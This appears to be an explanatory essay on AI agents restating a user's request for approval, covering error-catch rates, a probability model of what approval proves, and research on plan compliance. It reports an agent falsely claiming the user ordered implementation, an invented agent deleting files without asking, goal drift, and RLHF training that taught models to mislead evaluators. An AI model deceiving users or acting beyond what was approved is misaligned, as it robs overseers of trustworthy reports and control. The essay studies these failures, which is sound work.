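# Approving an AI agent's statement of what you want: which misunderstandings users can and cannot be expected to catch

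## What the agent states and what the user approves

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, running code, sending messages or spending money. People mostly give agents tasks in ordinary language, which can be misunderstood. One safeguard is for the agent to write down how it understood the request and wait for the user's approval before acting. If the user rejects the statement, they normally explain what is wrong and the agent revises it.

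The *restatement* is the text that the agent shows the user. The *interpreted objective* is what the agent takes the user to want. The user sees only the restatement, which may not cover all of the interpreted objective. *Approval* is the user's yes, which lets the agent proceed. Approval can be strong or weak evidence that the agent has understood the user, depending on what the restatement included, how the user read it and what the user was in a position to know.

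### Why an agent would ask at all

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, list twelve difficulties of working with agents. Three concern what users must tell the agent: the goal, their preferences about how to reach it, and what to do differently next time. Five concern what the agent must tell the user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused, and whether it achieved the goal. The remaining four apply to all communication between the two, including how much detail to give and how to let the user verify the agent's behavior. They drew the list from earlier research and their own experience building agents, and did not measure how often each problem occurs.

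The list is based on the idea of common ground, a term the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan used for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people must share to communicate. People build common ground by taking turns at presentation and acceptance. One person says something, and the other shows whether they understood by nodding, frowning or answering. When an agent restates what a user wants and the user approves it, they have the same exchange in writing, without the nods and frowns. Bansal and colleagues use the term for practical agreement about the task and do not suggest that an agent understands as a person does.

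They argue that users need some way to inspect the agent's understanding of a goal, because the agent can misunderstand or ignore even a clearly stated one. In one of their examples, a user asks for a business trip and the agent plans a holiday, with scenic flights, guided tours and a resort far from the meeting. Oddly, they discuss this under verification and don't include the agent's understanding of the goal among the five things it must tell the user. An agent could report faithfully on its abilities, its next steps and its side effects, and the user would still have to infer its goal from those reports.

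They propose that an agent ask permission before actions that use up resources, cannot be reversed or might go against the user's preferences, and perhaps go ahead without asking otherwise. Two of their invented cases illustrate the risks of asking too little and reporting too much. In the first, an agent that manages server storage deletes files it judges obsolete without asking, and critical project documents are lost. In the second, an agent that manages social media accounts reports everything, and the user, worn out by notifications, misses the important news that the agent has moved a post to the day of a sensitive industry event.

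### The duplicate contacts

Suppose a user writes, "Remove the duplicate contacts from our customer list before Friday's newsletter." The agent replies by restating the request in four labelled parts, or *fields*.

| Field | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Objective | Remove duplicate contacts from the customer list before Friday's newsletter. |
| Constraints | Finish by Thursday evening. Keep one record from each set of duplicates. |
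| Assumptions | A nightly backup of the list exists, so a restore can undo any mistake. |
| Non-goals | No changes to the text or the schedule of the newsletter. |

A *constraint* is a condition that the result, or the way of reaching it, must meet. An *assumption* is something the agent takes to be true about the world or the user without having heard it from anyone or checked it. A *non-goal* is an outcome the request might suggest but the agent will not pursue.

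A busy user might well approve this text. But four of the five faults below could be present without any change to its wording, and the other (fault A) would require changing one word.

- **A.** The agent writes "supplier list" in the first field. The user asked about customers, and the error is in plain view.
- **B.** To the agent, two records are duplicates if they have the same email address. The user means two records for the same person. A customer who signed up once from work and once from home stays on the list twice. "Duplicate" is here a *double reading*, a phrase that both sides accept but understand differently.
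- **C.** The agent does not say which record survives. One customer's older record carries an opt-out from marketing mail and the newer one does not. The agent keeps the newer record, the opt-out disappears with the older, and on Friday the newsletter goes to someone who had asked not to get it. This is an *omission*: something that will affect what the agent does, or that the user cares about, and that the restatement does not mention.
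- **D.** There is no nightly backup. The user may work in marketing and have no idea how the company stores its data.
- **E.** Two people share one address, say two partners in a small firm who both use the office mailbox. The user has never considered whether they are one contact or two. The agent cannot match the user's wish on this point, because the user has not formed one.

### Objective, plan, action, result

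In this example, the user approves an objective. Agents also ask users to approve a *plan*, which is the set of steps the agent proposes to take to reach the objective. They use a *permission prompt* to ask for approval of one action, such as running a command. Once the work is over, the user can accept or reject the result.

| What the user approves | The question before the user | In the example |
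|---|---|---|
| Objective | Is this what I want? | Remove duplicate contacts from the customer list |
| Plan | Is this a good way to get it? | Group records by email address, keep the newest in each group, delete the rest |
| Single action | May the agent do this now? | Delete 412 records from the customer table |
| Finished result | Is this what I asked for? | The list, 412 records shorter |

None of these can replace the others. A user who reads the plan closely might catch faults B and C, since the plan includes "by email address" and "keep the newest", but a sound plan can still serve the wrong goal. The permission prompt gives the exact number of records but doesn't help the user judge whether they are the right ones. The finished list is the best evidence, but it comes too late if fault D is present.

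Some systems combine several of these. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft whose agent works in a web browser, lets users edit the plan before it runs, approve irreversible actions, and check a summary with the final answer. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched twelve people use it. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The aquarium has separate prices for Washington State residents, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed, one because of a prompt from the system and the other by happening to watch at the right moment. The researchers conclude that agents make many such assumptions at decision points that can't be predicted during planning. A restatement written before the work starts can list only the assumptions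 the agent has already made.

### Where users meet the step today

Coding agents have made approving a plan routine. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the source until the user approves. The user can then approve the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or send the agent back to keep planning. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. As of November 2026, current versions start in auto mode by default in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. A user who approves a plan and lets the agent continue in auto mode may therefore see few prompts afterwards, which makes that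 one approval more important.

Other vendors have similar modes. xAI's *Plan Mode* is meant for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, and the agent can enter it without being asked when a task looks ambiguous. That helps when the agent is unsure, but it would probably not help with fault B, because an agent that takes "duplicate" to mean "same email address" has no reason to find the request ambiguous.

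Specification-first tools produce more text between the request and the code. Kiro, from Amazon Web Services, writes a requirements document, a design and a list of tasks. In Kiro's *Requirements first* workflow, the agent writes the design after the user confirms the requirements. Kiro's *Using specs for complex work* lists typing "LGTM" (looks good to me) as one way to approve the design. For features the team already understands well, Quick Spec generates all three documents with no approval in between.

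The clearest case of someone approving an objective alone comes from Anthropic's training material for software teams. Anthropic's *Capture intent* describes a procedure in which someone with an idea talks it through with Claude, which then writes a short file covering the problem, the proposed outcome, the constraints and the open questions. The sample file is for a portal where insurance customers can look up their claims. One of its constraints bars new personal data from the portal session, and an open question is whether outside loss adjusters need access too. The person who had the idea corrects whatever Claude misunderstood, and a product owner, who may be a different person, approves the file. According to Anthropic's *Requirements and design*, Claude writes a specification only after that approval, and the product owner reviews it. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default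 starting point* describes a separate step in which an engineer approves a plan covering which files change, in what order, and which tests will show that the change works.

Research agents ask for something in between. ChatGPT may ask the user clarifying questions. It then proposes a research plan that the user can change before the search begins, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Gemini also drafts a plan, and Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes two buttons for the user, "Edit plan" and "Start research".

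Shopping agents began by asking users to approve a single purchase. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) reported that in September 2025 a ChatGPT user could click "Buy" and confirm the order, shipping and payment in the chat. That form of checkout has not become a habit. In the survey data behind Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, completing a purchase ranked last among the things regular users of answer engines do there. OpenAI's *Using shopping research in ChatGPT* now directs users to the merchant to confirm the final price, availability and return policy before they buy.

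Payment standards come closer to having the agent restate what the user wants. AP2, a protocol for purchases that agents make on someone's behalf, has to handle orders such as "buy these tickets when they go on sale", where the user will be absent when payment is made. In the January 2026 version of AP2's *Core concepts*, the user signs an "Intent Mandate" beforehand, which includes the agent's plain-language account of how it understood the prompt. By June 2026, AP2 had given one role, the "Trusted Surface", the job of obtaining the user's informed consent before creating a signed mandate. A signature makes it easier to show later what the user agreed to, but it doesn't show that the user understood it.

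### The argument for relying on approval

People who rely on an approved restatement seldom spell out why they may. Spelled out, the reasoning needs five premises.

1. The restatement contains everything that matters.
2. The user and the agent read it alike.
3. The user can judge each statement in it.
4. The user does check it before saying yes.
5. The agent acts on what the user approved.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, the objective the user approves is the right one, and if premise 5 also holds, the agent pursues it. In the contacts example, fault C breaks premise 1 because the rule for choosing the surviving record is missing. Fault B breaks premise 2. Faults D and E both break premise 3, D because the user lacks a fact about the company's systems, and E because the user has no settled wish to compare the text with. Fault A doesn't break any of the first three premises. The wrong word is in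 the text, both sides read it the same way, and the user knows which list is meant, so catching the fault depends only on whether the user looks.

Fault A is also the easiest to study by experiment. Researchers can give people a mixture of right and wrong restatements and measure two rates. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong restatements that users reject or correct, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct ones that they reject. Both are necessary, since a user who rejected every restatement would have a perfect catch rate.

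If a premise fails, the objective may still be right, since someone can approve a restatement unread and be lucky, but the reason for confidence is gone. Strength in one premise does not make up for weakness in another. Even the most careful reader in the company will not find the opt-out in fault C, because no sentence mentions it. The premises can also conflict. An agent that tries to satisfy premise 1 by mentioning every detail produces a long text, which the user is less likely to read in full. Bansal and colleagues' overloaded social media user is in that position.

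Premise 5 is easy to overlook because it concerns the agent, not the reader. The procedure itself doesn't ensure that the agent's later actions match the words the user approved, so someone has to compare the two. Anthropic's instructions have a reviewer check the finished code against the approved plan, but they also have the team update the plan whenever the work departs from it. The reviewer may therefore be checking the code against a plan that has changed since the engineer approved it.

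## What a yes is evidence of

A yes is evidence that a restatement is right only to the extent that the user would be less likely to approve a wrong one. To quantify this, let *e* be the share of restatements that are wrong before anyone checks them, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate.

### The risk left after approval

Suppose an agent shows its users 1,000 restatements and 200 of them are wrong (e = 0.20). Careful users catch 90% of the wrong restatements (c = 0.90) and mistakenly reject 5% of the right ones (f = 0.05). They approve 20 wrong restatements and 760 right ones. Of the 780 they approve, 2.6% are wrong, compared with 20% of the original 1,000.

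In general, a restatement is wrong and approved with probability e(1 − c), and right and approved with probability (1 − e)(1 − f). The risk after a yes is the share of wrong restatements among all those that users approve:

P(wrong given yes) = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Less careful users might reject 3% of right restatements and catch only 13.6% of wrong ones, the catch rate in an experiment on visible errors discussed below. They would approve 173 of the 200 wrong restatements. The company's log would contain a human approval for every task, but about 18% of the approved objectives would still be wrong.

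| Out of 1,000 restatements, 200 of them wrong | Careful users | Less careful users |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate *c* | 90% | 13.6% |
| False rejection rate *f* | 5% | 3% |
| Wrong restatements approved | 20 | 173 |
| Right restatements approved | 760 | 776 |
| Risk that an approved restatement is wrong | 2.6% | 18% |

The formula is easier to use with odds. Before the user answers, the odds that the restatement is wrong are e to 1 − e. A yes multiplies them by (1 − c)/(1 − f), which is about 0.11 for the careful users and 0.89 for the others. If c = f, the multiplier is 1, so the risk stays at e and the yes provides no evidence about whether the restatement is right. This happens when users approve everything, since both rates are then zero. It also happens when users reject 30% of restatements at random, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that users are reading them.

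If c is lower than f, a yes raises the risk. This is plausible. In the contacts example, a correct restatement might include "keep the older record if it carries an opt-out", which looks odd and could lead the user to say no, while a faulty one that omits the rule reads smoothly.

The starting share *e* can matter more than how careful the user is. If the agent is wrong only 2% of the time, the less careful users end up with a risk of 1.8%, lower than the careful users had with the worse agent, even though their approval reduced the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. If an agent asks for approval only when a request looks difficult, *e* will be higher among the restatements it shows than across all its tasks, so the formula should use the error rate for the restatements shown rather than the overall rate.

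### One yes for several statements

A restatement usually makes several claims, and the user gives one answer to all of them. Suppose it makes eight claims, each with a 97% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is 1 − 0.97^8, or about 22%. Independence is a simplification. The chance would be 3% if the errors always occurred together and 24% if no two ever did.

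A long restatement can therefore have a high *e* even if every line is good. The user's yes also looks the same whether they considered all eight statements or checked the first two and trusted the rest.

### Why the catch rate depends on the error

A single catch rate averages over errors that differ greatly in how easy they are to see. Suppose half of the 200 wrong restatements contain a visible error, like the word "supplier" in fault A, and half contain a hidden one, like the double reading in fault B or the missing rule in fault C. Users catch 90% of the visible errors. They don't notice the hidden ones, so they reject those restatements only as often as correct ones, 5% of the time.

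The users approve 10 restatements with a visible error, 95 with a hidden one and 760 correct ones. They catch 47.5% of errors on average, and an approved restatement has a 12.1% chance of being wrong. Hidden errors made up half of all errors before the check and make up nine tenths of those that remain. If equally careful users reviewed the approved restatements again, the risk would fall only to 11.2%, because the same kind of care mainly removes visible errors, which are already rare.

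*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) sorts an agent's mistaken actions into three types. The agent can pick the wrong tool, as when a user asks it to request $30 from Daniel and it sends Daniel $30. It can pick the right tool and give it a wrong value. Or it can act on one reading of an ambiguous request, as when a user asks it to "handle" a payment request and it pays. The paper did not measure how often people catch each type, but users reading a restatement of their request would probably catch some types much more often than others. "Send $30 to Daniel" contradicts what the user said. A wrong digit in an account number does too, but is easier to miss. "Handle the payment request" repeats the user's words exactly and doesn't mention the decision to pay. A claim that users catch 80% of errors therefore means little without knowing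 how common each type was.

### The approved text as an observation

A restatement is often right for the cases the user was thinking of and wrong for others. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a similar problem for a robot that maximizes a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes. They propose that the robot treat the function as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

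In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, and she writes a reward function that favors dirt. Once in use, the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her function therefore gives lava an arbitrary score, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

Inverse reward design works backward from the function to the wish. For each candidate wish, the robot estimates V, the value under that wish of the behavior that Alice's function produces in the environment she designed for. The higher V is, the more likely it is that someone with that wish would have written that function. In the model, this probability is proportional to exp(βV), where β represents how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate wish.

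Alice's environment had no lava, so a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it would have written the same function. The function is therefore no evidence either way, and the robot stays uncertain about lava while becoming fairly confident about grass. It then plans cautiously by sampling plausible wishes, scoring each route by the wish it satisfies least, and taking the route with the highest score, which goes around the lava.

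Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also included 5% lava. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally, even with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that first labeled each patch of ground. The designer was also simulated and made only one simple kind of error. The researchers left systematic human mistakes for later work.

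An approved restatement can be treated the same way, though it is probably weaker evidence than Alice's function, since the user only accepted the text and didn't write it. Suppose the user in the contacts example approves "keep the newest record in each group" while picturing duplicates that are plain copies. The user may want the newest record whatever it contains, or the newest record so long as nobody's opt-out disappears. For plain copies, both wishes lead to the same list, so the user would have said yes under either. The agent therefore can't learn from the approval which wish is correct, for the same reason that it learns nothing from a yes when c = f.

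So when the agent finds an older record with an opt-out, the approval doesn't cover what to do. The agent could set both records aside, or report the conflict and wait, and neither option deletes anything. The method helps less with fault E, where two partners share one address. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the same model, assumes the designer implicitly knows the true objective, but here the user has not formed one.

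A user could fairly object that their approval was supposed to settle the matter. If the agent may treat every approved sentence as a clue to some deeper wish, the user can't know what they have authorized or count on a constraint to hold. Perhaps this user has thought about opt-outs, knows that another system blocks those addresses when the newsletter goes out, and wants the newest records. An agent that keeps the older ones anyway has replaced the user's decision with a guess based largely on what it believed about people before it met this user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if those starting beliefs give some weight to the true wish. They also note that a cautious robot would avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, along with bad ones.

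This objection is convincing against an agent that overrides the text, but much less so against one that asks the user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the method's key use to be asking the designer follow-up questions. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to follow the text in cases the user plainly had in mind, and otherwise to stop and report the new facts. The agent still has to judge which cases those are, and if it is too cautious, the user may get so many questions that they stop reading them.

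### Whether the approved text governs the agent

All of this assumes premise 5, that the agent acts on what the user approved. The crudest failure is an agent that doesn't wait for the user's answer. In *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, an undated thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a reply confirms a bug in which Plan Mode went straight to implementation. The agent also falsely claimed that the user had told it to implement the plan. This is an ordinary software fault, and a vendor can fix it by having the program, not the model, control the switch from planning to acting.

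Even when the agent waits for approval, the plan may have little influence on what it does afterward. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software. Its standard instructions contain a four-step plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Nothing enforces this plan, and the model chooses each action based on everything in its context, of which the plan is a small and shrinking part.

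Each run's overall score is the cube root of the product of three scores: the share of planned steps that appear at all, the share that appear in the right order, and the absence of steps outside the plan. A run that finds the code and patches it but skips both tests gets 0.5 for steps, 0.5 for order and 1 for adding nothing extra. Its overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63, which can look respectable even though both tests are missing.

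The models differed in how closely they followed the plan. Devstral-small performed the planned steps in order but added many others. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. More importantly, when Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still mostly went through the same four steps, and GPT-5 mini through a subset of them, presumably because both had learned the routine in training. When the researchers moved the patch ahead of the reproduction step in the plan, Devstral-small often kept to its usual order.

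An agent whose behavior matches an approved plan may therefore be following the plan or its own habit. Matching behavior is good evidence that the agent followed the plan only if the agent would have acted differently without it. In the contacts example, "finish by Thursday evening" is a better test than "keep one record from each set of duplicates", which almost any agent would do anyway.

Departures from the plan were not always harmful. Each of the four models fixed some bugs only when it had no plan, partly by chance and partly because a bad reproduction test had misled it when it had one. But overall, removing the plan lowered every model's success rate. Repeating the plan every five steps improved compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and raised success rates across the models, so repeating an approved restatement is an easy precaution too. The plan in these experiments was a general routine written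 by the tool's developers, and all four models were small or dated by late 2026. An agent might more closely follow a plan written for one task that the user has just approved.

Many software teams keep a file of standing instructions that coding agents load at the start of every session. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of such files from 268 real projects, along with 6,541 sets of code changes made by agents, and wrote scripts to check whether the changes complied. Where the scripts could measure compliance, agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never.

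If approved constraints behave the same way, the main risk is that a particular constraint never has any effect, however often users approve it, rather than that an agent occasionally slips on any of them. Restatements may not show the same split, because those files are long-lived and general, and the scripts could check only instructions that leave traces in code. A team could still look for such constraints by recording which approved constraints its agent has broken.

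Long tasks add the risk of *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually moves away from the objective it was given. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found some drift in every agent it tested, in runs of more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated hedge fund and told them to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models tested showed essentially no drift.

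The results were different when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. The instruction to maximize profit was still there, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. This matters for approval because agents often hand work to one another or continue from a long history. An approved objective at the start of that history may influence an agent less than 30 later steps of contrary behavior.

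Menon and colleagues also found that precise wording can help. GPT-5-mini did not consistently return fully to the profit goal until the instructions stated that the whole budget, including stocks the fund already held, had to serve that goal. The added sentence made little difference for most of the other models.

A user may change their mind after approving a restatement, which then describes an earlier wish. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned fixed problems into conversations in which a simulated user reveals details late, revises earlier ones and switches tasks. By the last turn, the model has everything it needs to solve the original problem. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics and from 86% to 80% on software tasks. GPT 5.1's score fell from 72% to zero on the software tasks, where it tended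 to run out of tool calls. The experiments had no approval step, but they suggest that an agent may act on a mixture of old and new wishes that the user never approved.

Another program can check each action before the agent carries it out. ProvenanceGuard, the system She and colleagues built, blocks a tool call unless it can trace the choice of tool, the values and the interpretation back to the user's request, the tool's documentation or earlier results. Across eleven underlying models, a plain AI judge wrongly passed an average of 44.3% of the misaligned runs in one benchmark and 32.4% in another. ProvenanceGuard reduced these misses to 2.1% and 18.7%. A natural extension would be to add the approved restatement to the evidence, which would directly support premise 5. However, the check would then miss errors that come from the restatement itself. If the user has approved "remove duplicates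 where the email address matches", an action that leaves a customer with two email addresses on the list twice can still be traced to the approved text.

### What training on approval favors

Approvals are cheap data, and a developer might be tempted to train an agent to write restatements that users accept. The share of restatements that get a yes is

P(yes) = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)

The share of restatements users approve rises if the agent makes fewer errors (lower *e*) or if its errors become harder to catch (lower *c*). Suppose 20% of restatements are wrong (*e* = 0.20), users catch 90% of those (*c* = 0.90), and they reject 5% of correct ones (*f* = 0.05). They then approve 78% of restatements. If the agent eliminated all its errors, they would approve 95%. If it made just as many errors but users caught only 13.6% of them, they would approve 93%. Training on approval alone would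 therefore reward the two changes almost equally.

Training on approval could push an agent toward the double readings and omissions in faults B and C, even if nobody intends it and the restatements contain nothing false. Repeating the user's own words is a safe way to get a yes, and so is leaving out a rule the user might dispute. This is a prediction from the arithmetic; the evidence comes from related tasks, and the best-known piece of it is disputed.

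*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, developers collect human ratings of a model's answers, train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

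Training made the evaluators approve more outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The researchers report a false positive rate, meaning how often people accepted wrong outputs. This rate is 1 − c in this report's terms, not *f*.

| Task and training signal | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 59.0% | 34.9% | +6.0 points |
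| Story questions, general reward model | 53.3% | 29.8% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests as the reward | 70.4% | 52.1% | +14.3 points |

The evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the story questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. The trained model was better at inventing plausible quotations and at keeping its arguments consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. If e were 0.20 and f 0.05, the fall in the first row would raise the risk after a yes from about 10% to about 15%.

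Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original paper's code and found serious problems. In the story task, the training program cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story. Under those conditions, a model can learn little except how to sound right. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since people who check answers under time pressure don't read everything either. Their paper, however, doesn't mention the cuts and presents the training as standard practice.

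Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. When they went back to shortened stories and hid them from the reward model, accuracy hardly improved, but reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. The original result therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text. They repeated only one of the three settings and none of the human evaluations. They also consider it clearly true that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems that optimized for user feedback.

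The surviving claim is narrower than the original title, but it is relevant to restatements. Misleading outputs are most likely when the person or model approving an answer can't see what makes it right. Users know their own wishes, so for fault A they are far better placed than a reward model without the story. For fault D, the backup that doesn't exist, they are in much the same position as that reward model.

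Other recent experiments suggest the same thing, though they didn't involve approval of a restatement. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that using a reward model to make chat models more persuasive on political questions raised persuasiveness by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22. Those models were trained to persuade, which is more direct pressure than seeking approval. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that when Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer, error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 points higher and the models agreed with false beliefs more often. It also reports that Cheng and colleagues found that models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did, and that users preferred the validating answers.

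A developer who wants to use approvals in training can pair them with a signal that the wording of a restatement can't easily influence. As a comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often. A restatement has no answer key, but the corrections users sometimes have to make to the finished work after approving the objective can serve as a partial one. This check would still miss some faults, such as when the marketing manager never hears from the customer whose opt-out disappeared.

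## Visible errors and how often people catch them

Fault A, the "supplier list" that should have been a customer list, should be the easiest of the five to catch, because catching it depends only on whether the user checks the text before approving it (premise 4). Users who miss an error like this are unlikely to catch an ambiguous word or a missing sentence, so the catch rate for visible errors is roughly an upper limit for the other faults.

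No published study appears to plant errors in an AI agent's four-field restatement and count how many users catch them. The nearest evidence comes from other settings where one person or system states something and another checks it. Air traffic controllers check what pilots repeat over the radio, callers check what telephone booking systems repeat, and users of AI agents check commands and plans. Later sections cover voters checking ballots and engineers reading formal specifications. Catch rates in the settings covered here range from about 5% to about 90%, so the conditions of the check matter a great deal.

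### Readbacks on the radio

When an air traffic controller gives a pilot an instruction, such as a new altitude, the pilot normally repeats it. The controller listens to this repetition, called a *readback*, for mistakes. Like the user facing fault A, the controller knows what they said and only has to notice that the readback differs.

Kim Cardosi, a researcher working for the US Department of Transportation, analyzed recordings of these exchanges in three studies, each using about 48 hours of tape. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered centers that handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered airport towers. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered the facilities that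 guide aircraft toward and away from airports.

| Airspace | Wrong readbacks | Corrected by the controller | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between airports | 27 | 24 | 89% |
| Airport towers | 19 | 12 | 63% |
| Approach and departure | 81 | 49 | 60% |

Controllers, whose job includes listening for exactly this kind of mistake, corrected 85 of the 127 wrong readbacks, or 67%. The first row has a much higher correction rate than the others, but it rests on only three misses, and two more would have lowered it to 81%. In an earlier study of approach control by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold, cited by Cardosi, controllers corrected only half. The recordings are also old. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix report that full readbacks rose from 60% in the 1996 study to more than 82% in 2004, so controllers now hear more of what the pilot understood.

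Controllers caught some kinds of error more often than others. On the approach recordings, they corrected 11 of 14 wrong altitudes (79%) and 16 of 21 wrong radio frequencies (76%), but only 5 of 10 wrong speeds and 13 of 29 wrong headings (45%). (The study's text gives 55% for headings, but its table lists 16 of the 29 as missed.) Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers caught more of the wrong altitudes and frequencies because they assign the same ones routinely. A wrong value is easier to notice if you already know which values are normal. A marketing manager who never deals with suppliers would probably notice "supplier list", while someone who looks after both lists would be less likely to.

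One of the missed errors is especially relevant to restatements with labelled fields. A controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and slow to a speed of 210. The pilot read back a speed of 310 and a heading of 210, and the controller didn't notice that the numbers were swapped. Similarly, a user might want the customer list cleaned and the supplier list left alone. If the agent puts suppliers under the objective and customers under the non-goals, the user could miss the swap because all the expected words are there.

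In another case from the en route recordings, one readback contained two errors. The controller gave an altitude, an altimeter setting of 2997 and a speed of 200 knots. The pilot repeated the altitude correctly but gave 300 knots for the speed and 2977 for the altimeter. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which the pilot had said last, but missed the speed. So catching one error is weak evidence that someone has checked the rest. A user who rejects a restatement because the date is wrong, then approves the corrected version, may never have looked at the name of the list.

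Pilots also made readback errors more often when instructions were longer. In en route control, instructions with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but 26% of the readback errors. Length therefore raised *e*, but the studies don't show that controllers missed more errors in longer readbacks, so its effect on *c* is unknown.

Radio communication works as well as it does mainly because pilots seldom get the message wrong. On the approach recordings, about 1% of readbacks contained an error, and controllers' corrections reduced that to about 0.4%. Cardosi considers it unrealistic to expect controllers to catch every error while doing their other work, and doubts that telling people to pay attention would help. She recommends that pilots ask when they are unsure. Some pilots instead read back their best guess and hope the controller will catch it if it is wrong. An agent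 does much the same when it is unsure which list the user means, writes down the more likely one and waits for approval.

These figures apply only partly to restatements. Controllers are trained for the task and hear the readback seconds after giving the instruction, which should help them catch errors. But they listen while managing other aircraft and can't replay what they heard, whereas a user can reread both the restatement and the original request. The tapes also don't show whether a controller missed an error or noticed it and let it go. For example, pilots and controllers sometimes used different call signs for the same aircraft, and en route controllers corrected only 39% of these mismatches. Some may have decided the mismatch wasn't worth correcting, since they could also recognize the aircraft by its position and the pilot's voice. None of the mismatches led to a serious problem.

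### Asking directly and asking in passing

Early telephone systems for travel information and bookings often misheard their callers, so they had to check what they had understood. *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, by Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of checking. Suppose a caller says they want to go to Swalmen, a town in the Netherlands. With *explicit* confirmation, the system asks, "Do you want to go to Swalmen?" With *implicit* confirmation, it asks, "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?" The implicit question saves a turn because it repeats the destination while asking for the next piece of information.

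Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, counted how often people corrected each kind in 449 calls to RoomLine, a system for reserving conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. He also counted a third kind, in which the system happened to mention earlier information while asking about something else.

| How RoomLine repeated the information | Wrong values | Users corrected | Right values | Users "corrected" |
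|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: "Did you say 10 a.m.?" | 279 | 250 (90%) | 1,159 | 0 |
| Implicit: "Starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?" | 229 | 111 (48%) | 554 | 2 |
| Mentioned in passing: "I found 3 rooms Monday ..." | 457 | 138 (30%) | 2,725 | 11 |

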